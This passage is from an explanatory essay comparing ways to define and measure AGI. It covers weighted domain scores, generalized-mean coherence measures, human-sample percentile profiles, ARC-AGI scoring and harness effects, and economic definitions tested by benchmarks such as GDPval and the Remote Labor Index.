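This answer works well for Raven's puzzles, but it leaves two problems. One is that some tests work only because of how people's minds operate. People take longer to name the colour of the ink when the printed word names a different colour, a delay called the Stroop effect. Hendrycks and colleagues use the size of this delay to test how quickly a system can name things, and set the limit at 90 milliseconds. People show this delay because reading is automatic and hard to suppress. A program might show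 no delay just because it processes text and colour differently, which would reveal little about how quickly it can recall a name.

The other problem is that each broad ability in CHC theory groups skills that go together in people but may not in a machine. GPT-5 earned its 3 points for speed by reading, writing and calculating quickly, and earned none for the other seven speed tests, such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. It scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgment. A person with that score would typically be mediocre at all three.

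### What an average hides

GPT-5 has what researchers call a *jagged profile*, meaning that its ability is far above human level on some tasks and far below on others. Adding up ten domains can conceal this. Suppose that one invented system, Even, scores 90% in every domain, and another, Forgetful, scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Both have a total of 90:

- Even: (10 × 90) / 10 = 90
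- Forgetful: (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90

A system that scored about equally well on all ten abilities could learn a new job, if a little imperfectly. A system with a total of 90 but no long-term memory would be brilliant each morning and have to start again the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this second case as a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. The advice is sensible, but news reports usually quote only the total.

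The weights are open to a similar complaint. Three domains that depend heavily on written text (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would drop to about 44. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that any single score needs some set of weights, that equal weights favour breadth, and that other choices could be reasonable. The score of 57 fairly summarises GPT-5 under one set of choices, but it does not mean that OpenAI had covered 57% of the distance to AGI.

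Averages are less misleading for people, because someone who scores well on one mental ability tends to score well on others. Few people resemble Forgetful, and a person's average is a fairly good guide to each separate score.

### A stricter way of combining the scores

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains but changes how they are combined. His argument is that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for failure in another, whereas in both minds and machines the weakest part often limits the whole. He therefore uses a family of averages called generalized means:

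AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores from 0 to 100, and p sets how far strong domains can compensate for weak ones. If p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which also gives a car's average speed over equal distances. A car that drives half of a route at 100 km/h and the other half at 10 km/h averages only about 18 km/h, because it spends most of the time on the slow half.

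A score of exactly zero would reduce the result to zero whenever p is zero or below, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks. Forgetful's zero becomes 0.0001 on the scale of 0 to 100. At p = 0.5, the calculation takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the average. Nine of Forgetful's roots are 10 and the last is 0.01, so the average is 9.001 and the result is about 81. At p = 0, the result is the tenth root of 100⁹ × 0.0001, which is about 25.

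Fourati's final measure is the average of AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which equals the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. With this measure, no one has to pick a single value of p.

| Value of p | Even | Forgetful | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 90 | 90 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 81 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 90 | 25 | 0 | 16 |
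| −0.5 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure | 90 | 38 | 7 | 24 |

The figures for the two GPT models come from Fourati, who starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Even stays at 90 throughout because all its scores are the same. Forgetful loses more than half of its score, which fits the intuition that it is much less general than Even.

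The size of the loss depends on the floor, however. If the floor were 1% of full marks, Forgetful would score about 56 instead of 38 with the same abilities. No test of memory is accurate to one part in a million, although Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. He also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for long-term memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average is only 3 points higher, at 61, but its coherence score is about 55, more than double GPT-5's. A single zero was therefore responsible for most of the gap between GPT-5's average of 58 and its coherence score of 24. A developer could use this comparison to see which weakness to repair first.

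Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 on his measure than to its 58. This is weak evidence because ARC-AGI-2 and his measure test different things, and harder or easier puzzles would have changed how closely the scores match.

He then also applies the geometric mean within each domain, which lowers GPT-5's 60% for hearing to nearly zero because the model fails at rhythm, music and telling speech sounds apart. He therefore regards even 24 as an upper limit. But any ability can be divided into ever smaller parts, and the more parts there are, the more likely a system or a person is to fail completely at one of them and score very low for the whole ability, as a tone-deaf person would for hearing.

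Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks that Google DeepMind reported for its Gemini 3 Pro model and obtained a coherence score of 67. This is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but the two scores do not cover the same abilities, because the 17 benchmarks include no test of lasting memory. Fourati warns against reading such scores as progress toward AGI when essential abilities are missing.

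How strict the average should be depends on what the system is for. A translator can do an excellent job on a single contract without remembering it two days later, so the ordinary average is not misleading for that work. But an assistant who works with the same clients for years can't make up for a lack of memory by being better at mathematics. AGI is supposed to cover both kinds of work, so Fourati has good reason to want a stricter average, even if his exact numbers deserve little weight.

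### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who traced the term back to Gubrud, published a different scheme in March 2026. They complained that earlier ones, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover the full range of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their own list draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as on intelligence testing. It has eight basic faculties:

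- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is likely to be wrong
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to report it separately for every faculty. Mathematics and reading each have their own domain in the other scheme but are small parts of broader faculties here, so a model that is good mainly at school subjects would get less credit for them.

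To evaluate a system, researchers first give it a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent body checks the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might beat 95% of the sample at reasoning and 20% at learning. The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score, so evaluators don't have to weight the faculties, and a high result in one can't offset a low result in another. They still have to decide how to combine the tasks within each faculty.

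According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though they would still want further checks before drawing conclusions. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, an article for *Fortune*, reports that Burnell and colleagues set the median in all ten as the minimum for AGI, but their paper doesn't name a profile at which a system becomes AGI.

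Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is also difficult. Half of the sample falls below the median in each one, so if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it in all ten (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). The true share must be larger because human abilities tend to go together, but most ordinary, capable adults would still fall short in at least one. A machine with this profile would be more evenly capable than the typical person.

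The two schemes could also disagree about the same system because they treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and web search as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a missing ability, and switch off outside tools in their memory tests. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and judge only how well it keeps track of information over time. Forgetful could do well on Burnell and colleagues' memory tests if the software around it saved notes that let it answer questions about Monday's story on Wednesday.

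Someone choosing a product would naturally test the whole system, because that is what they will use. But Burnell and colleagues admit that under this approach a model counts as more intelligent when engineers improve the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. And if a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

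The DeepMind scheme's main limitation is that much of it does not exist yet. The paper profiles hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. According to Kahn, the company offered $200,000 in prizes for outside researchers to build tests in the five weakest areas. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects practical work. The DeepMind scheme is better designed than the older one, but only the older one has been used to score real models.

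### Which humans?

Shane Legg's informal definition of AGI refers to what people can typically do, and Kahn asks which things and which people. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the same objection more formally. He argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks for comparing them. He calls it a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a theoretical definition. Like Pennachin and Goertzel, he doubts that people are general in any strict sense, noting that humans fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

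Whether a system matches human ability can depend on which people it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a system scores higher on a mathematics test than 85% of all adults, 60% of adults who finished secondary school and 20% of engineers. The same answers put it above the median for the first two groups and well below the median for engineers.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything they test, and that by "well-educated adult" they do not mean a person with a college degree. Many graduates would fall short of full marks, which require a result in the top tenth on Raven's puzzles, competition-level algebra, some calculus, and the ability to recognise famous people and songs. A Kenyan lawyer might also lose points for not knowing the next word of the song "White Christmas". They concede that their examples are in English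 and tied to American culture, and suggest that later researchers adapt the tests to other languages and cultures. They published totals for two models and no people, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would score.

Burnell and colleagues have a better answer, because they specify who belongs in the sample and would test those people. They leave out adults without an upper secondary education because, they argue, many real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop through schooling. This choice excludes a large part of the world's population, but readers can see it and allow for it. Majumdar's position leaves room for this answer, since he thinks a claim of generality makes sense once it specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Specifying the sample also defines "human", which makes the claim possible to check.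 But someone who thinks AGI should equal the best specialist in every field will not accept a sample of ordinary adults, however carefully chosen.

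## AGI as learning new skills as efficiently as people

The ten-domain score and the DeepMind profile both compare a system's results with people's at the time of the test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then at Google, argues that such results reveal little about intelligence unless one also knows how the system acquired its skill. With the paper, he published a set of puzzles that he hoped would be a better measure. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which develops new versions of the puzzles and runs competitions to solve them.

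### Skill that a developer can buy

A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and can probably learn many other things too. A machine can play just as well without being good at learning. Its programmers can write their own knowledge of the game into it, or train it on so many games that it seldom meets a position very different from one it has seen. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* puts it, developers can "buy" skill with prior knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system copes with anything new.

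Chollet's remedy is to count what the skill cost. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, given how much it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far it had to go beyond that experience. In simplified form:

I = average over all tasks T of [ w(T) × GD(T) / (P(T) + E(T)) ]

- I is the system's intelligence over the chosen range of tasks.
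- w(T) is a weight for how much skill at task T is worth.
- GD(T) is the *generalisation difficulty*: the share of the solution that the system could not simply carry over from its training. It is 0 if the best solution to the training examples also solves the task, and close to 1 if almost everything has to be new.
- P(T) stands for *priors*, meaning how much of the solution the system had before it began to learn.
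- E(T) stands for *experience*, meaning how much relevant new information the system received while learning.

Chollet's full version also averages over the different courses of training that could bring the system to a required level of skill. In an example with invented values, three programs might learn a new card game to the same standard. The game has a weight of 1 and, for simplicity, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for all three.

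| Program | P | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly from a few games | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 |
| Needs an enormous number of games | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 |
| Has most of the strategy written in by hand | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 / 1 = 0.6 |

The three programs would do equally well in a tournament, but by this measure the one that learned quickly is ten times as intelligent as the one that needed an enormous number of games. Legg and Hutter's formula would score them equally on this game, because it counts the rewards an agent collects, regardless of what it took to earn them. Both formulas are hard to use in practice because they rely on the length of a shortest program, which nobody can calculate.

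ARC Prize's working definition of AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the newest version of the tests, gives a slightly more demanding definition, in which AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

Under this definition, a machine that learned as quickly as a person but had only just started up would qualify, even though it could not yet do any job, while a machine that did every existing job after training on most of the internet might not. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but one of its speakers doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to this. The commentary does not offer a rival measure. The speaker's doubt seems reasonable about the word "intelligence" but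 is a weaker objection to a definition of generality.

### From static puzzles to games

Because nobody can calculate the formula, ARC Prize sets tasks on which built-in skills, or skills learned from large amounts of training data, should help little. Each task is meant to be new, and solving it requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and can block one another, or a basic grasp of shapes and symmetry.

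In ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every shape that encloses a hole might turn blue. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Scores then jumped with o3, one of the first models OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

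ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which may combine several steps or depend on what a symbol in the grid stands for. An average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. Models now get almost the maximum score on both. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

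ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers, and the prompt did not name the test or mention any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour scheme of the public ARC puzzles. The test puzzles are private, so this does not show that the model had seen the answers. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that the test puzzles are no longer very new to it.

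ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses another 55, the *semi-private* set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and the picture changes only after the player acts. The model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. A player therefore has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

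### Scoring by number of actions

In the earlier tests an answer was right or wrong. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs to finish each level on first meeting it, including those spent on finding out how the game works. The score for a level is:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 20 actions, and a system spends 18 actions discovering that one key moves a block and another rotates it, then 22 more getting the block to the exit, its score is (20/40)² = 25%. With 80 actions, it would have scored about 6%. With 16, the formula gives 156%, which the cap reduces to 115%. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that get through a level by trying everything. Because the cap is above 100%, a system can make up for one slightly slow level, but a lucky shortcut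 can't dominate the result.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. A system that finishes only the first five levels of a six-level game can score at most 15/21, or about 71%, however few actions it used. ARC Prize then averages the game scores to get the final score, which can't exceed 100%.

The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a system may reason for an hour between moves without losing points. ARC Prize considered time, computing power, data and risk as measures of efficiency. It settled on actions because they partly reflect data and risk, and because it can count them the same way for people and machines. But the action count covers only experience inside the game and leaves out the experience a model brings from training, which is a large part of Chollet's formula. ARC Prize tries to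 make that experience useless by keeping the games unfamiliar, but a model whose developer had trained it on thousands of similar games would still have an advantage that the score doesn't deduct.

### People solve every game, but the average person doesn't

ARC Prize got its human baseline by paying about 500 members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Its counts range from 458 people in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* to 486 in the paper. The participants had a range of occupations, and ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants got one attempt at each game. They received a fee of roughly $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

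ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published in July 2026, estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because the first figure is the share of games that humans can solve and the second is the average tester's score.

The 100% means that each game in the benchmark was finished by at least two testers. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished, so this figure had to be 100%. The 48% is an estimate of the score a typical tester earned, including those who gave up halfway and those who finished slowly. Suppose ten people try a game. Four finish it, with scores of 100%, 100%, 80% and 60%, and the other six get stuck and average 20%. The game counts as solvable by humans, although the average score is 46%.

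The published results for the 25 public games fit this explanation. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. OpenAI had a reason to publish a low human figure, since it was arguing that the benchmark understated its model's ability. Judging by the raw data, though, its estimate seems about right. The average would probably be lower on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize describes as significantly harder for both people and machines.

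The two figures are easy to mix up. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto explains why 7.8% is such a low score for a leading model by claiming that humans "reliably score >90%". In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and "<1% AI solved" basically p-hacking, meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get a striking result. momom2 is right that the slogan compares the best few people on each game with the average result of a machine, but the charge is too harsh, because ARC Prize publishes its rules for choosing games and setting the baseline. The figures for the previous version were also easy to mix up. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that people averaged 53% or less on its semi-private tasks, although ARC Prize had checked that people could solve all of them.

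### The scores of 2026

At the launch in March, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize then made the scoring slightly more lenient. Previously, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, which sometimes depended on a lucky early choice, and the cap was 100%. Under the new rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

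The following scores are for the semi-private games, run with the minimal software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, now called the Standard harness.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, as rescored | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, and Astra scored 99.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it replies.

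| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
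| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score much more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

### What the second harness preserves

A language model plays a game through a series of separate requests. The harness sends it the current picture, the model replies with a move, and the harness sends another request showing what happened. With the Standard harness, the model loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply. Astra dealt with this by inventing a dense shorthand. One of its notes recorded the turn number, Astra's position on the grid, and that it was carrying nothing and facing west.

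The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own products. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses *compaction* to replace older material with a summary when the conversation becomes too long. The model therefore doesn't have to work out the same things again. In games that Astra finished with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time.

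The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when they all get the same minimal help. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, since the testers in San Francisco could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for each model.

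The news site TNW is more critical. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests in its headline that the score was due to the adapter, and describes what scored 99.9% as an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. But TNW also acknowledges that any developer can switch on the same features. ARC Prize has mainly been concerned about harnesses built for particular games. In one early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains no game-specific strategies, so the ability to solve the games still had to come from Astra.

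It still isn't fair to compare Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness. OpenAI's announcement lists the figure in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and mentions only in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings. In July, OpenAI had reported that those settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gap between Astra and Sol comes from the newer model and how much from the changed settings. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, so its 30.2% doesn't show the most it can do either.

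Earlier news coverage made a similar mistake in OpenAI's favour. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and noted that the harnesses differed. But the games differed too, because OpenAI had used the easier public set. On the Standard harness and the semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7%, about twice Claude Opus 5's score and eight times Sol's, which is still a very large improvement for a few months.

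Astra also did well on efficiency, the measure ARC Prize cares about most. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

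Astra matched people in the number of actions it took, but its result looks less efficient in terms of money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A definition of AGI based on learning efficiency therefore has to specify which resource it counts.

### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

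OpenAI's president suggested that Astra might be AGI, but ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It called the model a step change and gave two main reasons for not calling it AGI. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules, actions that always have the same effect, and a definite way to win. Real work is often open-ended, and part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a good result. ARC Prize also said it had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

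The first reason follows from ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn *any* skill a person can. The games deliberately exclude language and culture, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes, so they can't show whether a system could learn to negotiate a contract or train as a nurse over several months. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

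ARC Prize has contributed to the confusion, however. When it released the human data, it wrote that AGI would be here "when a system can learn like a human", and called the data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI had not arrived. Readers could reasonably infer that a machine that beat the human baseline would be AGI, but this does not follow. If AGI must be able to learn any skill that people can, a system that fails at simple games is not AGI, but success at them leaves every other skill untested.

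A company might fairly object that the target moves whenever a machine reaches it, and ask what result would be enough. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in the post where it celebrated o3's success on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 followed, Astra nearly completed it within six months, and ARC Prize is already considering what should come next.

Chollet answered a general form of this complaint in 2019. People used to assume that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, because people do. When a machine without it won, the assumption proved wrong, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as the test. ARC Prize also did not invent the excuse after Astra's result. Its paper on ARC-AGI-3, which predates Astra by months, describes the purpose of the series as measuring the gap between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target".

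This is a good defence as long as ordinary people can pass each new test. The series would then end when nobody could find a task that people learn easily and machines don't. But ARC Prize says the next generation of tests may cover open-ended innovation and *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system helps to build a better one. Few of the people who played the games in San Francisco could do either. If ARC Prize requires these abilities before calling a machine AGI, it will have raised the standard above the human level in its own definition.

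## AGI as doing paid work, and AGI as a contract term

Economic definitions of AGI depend on whether a system can do the work that employers pay people to do. Unlike ARC Prize's definition, they don't depend on how the system acquired its skills. The best known is in OpenAI's Charter, an April 2018 statement of principles that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

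### What the Charter's words require

*Highly autonomous* excludes a system that needs a person to direct every step, however good its output. The Charter does not specify how much supervision is allowed. If software drafts all of an office's tax returns and an accountant checks and signs them, the software might be a very good tool or a nearly autonomous worker, depending on how often she has to correct it.

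The word *systems* is plural, so it is unclear whether one machine has to do all the work. A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might together satisfy the definition, though few people would call any of them general.

Matching human performance is not enough to *outperform humans*. Morris and colleagues read the phrase as roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but the Charter names no percentile or comparison group. The Charter also doesn't mention cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but a thousand times cheaper would take much of the professional's business without outperforming her in quality.

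*Most economically valuable work* presumably means more than half of it, but the share could be measured in tasks, jobs or money. The phrase seems to leave out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. It includes physical work, which many people who discuss AGI leave out.

### One machine, several verdicts

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations, each with ten tasks. A machine is better than people at some of the tasks.

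| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay per worker | Total pay | Tasks at which the machine is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 10 of 10 |
| Accountants | 10 | $100,000 | $1.0 million | 10 of 10 |
| Call-centre agents | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8 million | 8 of 10 |
| Nurses | 20 | $80,000 | $1.6 million | 3 of 10 |
| Cleaners | 30 | $30,000 | $0.9 million | 0 of 10 |

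The machine is better at 31 of the 50 tasks, or 62%, so it is AGI if we count tasks. But it can take over whole jobs only from the developers and accountants, who make up 30% of the workers, so it is not AGI if we count jobs. Those two groups earn $4.0 million of the $7.3 million in wages, or 55%, so it is AGI if we count wages.

If only desk work counts, the nurses and cleaners are excluded. The machine can then do the whole job of 30 of the remaining 50 workers, so it also passes when jobs are counted.

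Counting by wages has another problem, because a machine that does a job cheaply may reduce what the job pays. If developers' pay fell by half, the developers and accountants would earn $2.5 million out of $5.8 million, or 43%. The machine would no longer qualify, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Anyone who counts by wages therefore has to say which year's wages they are using.

### Getting a job and making money

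The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, a program would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress. "Acceptably" is a lower standard than the Charter's "outperform". Nilsson also thought researchers should build systems that can be taught a job, like a new employee, instead of writing a separate program for each one. This approach requires each system to be general, whereas a collection of specialized systems could meet the Charter's definition because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

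Other tests measure how much money a system can make. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI starts with $100,000 and has a few months to turn it into $1 million online. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and regarded it as a stage before AGI. This was sensible, because the test is a poor measure of generality. Most competent adults would fail it, and a narrow trading program might pass with some luck.

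Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, used an even larger sum in March 2026, in the remark that gave Kahn's *Fortune* article its title. The podcast host Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang replied that AGI was already here. He was thinking of something like an app that becomes popular for a while, and he said such systems had no chance of building another Nvidia, so his claim was much smaller than the headline suggested. A company's valuation also depends on what investors are willing to pay, and in a boom they can pay a lot for a company that has achieved very little.

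One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick, describes a more modest version. Mollick told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. This is impressive work, but it will take a year of sales to find out whether the business earns $20,000.

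Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition. He points out that the definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

### Two benchmarks made from paid work

*GDPval*, a paper from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), presents a benchmark built from samples of paid work. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and, within each, the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment company might have to prepare a price quotation from a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared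 the machine's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called it a tie.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work passes.

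| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety (a US non-profit) and the data company Scale AI |
| Size | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in the 2025 paper | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
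| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The gap was as large for a single model, GPT-5.2, which at a very high effort setting won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Over half of the GDPval tasks involve research, and the results are mostly text or office documents, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index has more visual work because evaluators have to be able to inspect the results in a web browser. In the 2025 tests, one AI delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The early tests also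 handicapped the AIs with a one-hour limit and no access to programs such as Photoshop.

The standards also differ. A GDPval grader chooses between two documents, while an evaluator for the Remote Labor Index has to imagine being the client. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether GDPval graders judge as a paying customer would or go by superficial qualities. Project length is probably not the main explanation for the difference in results. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) found that the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

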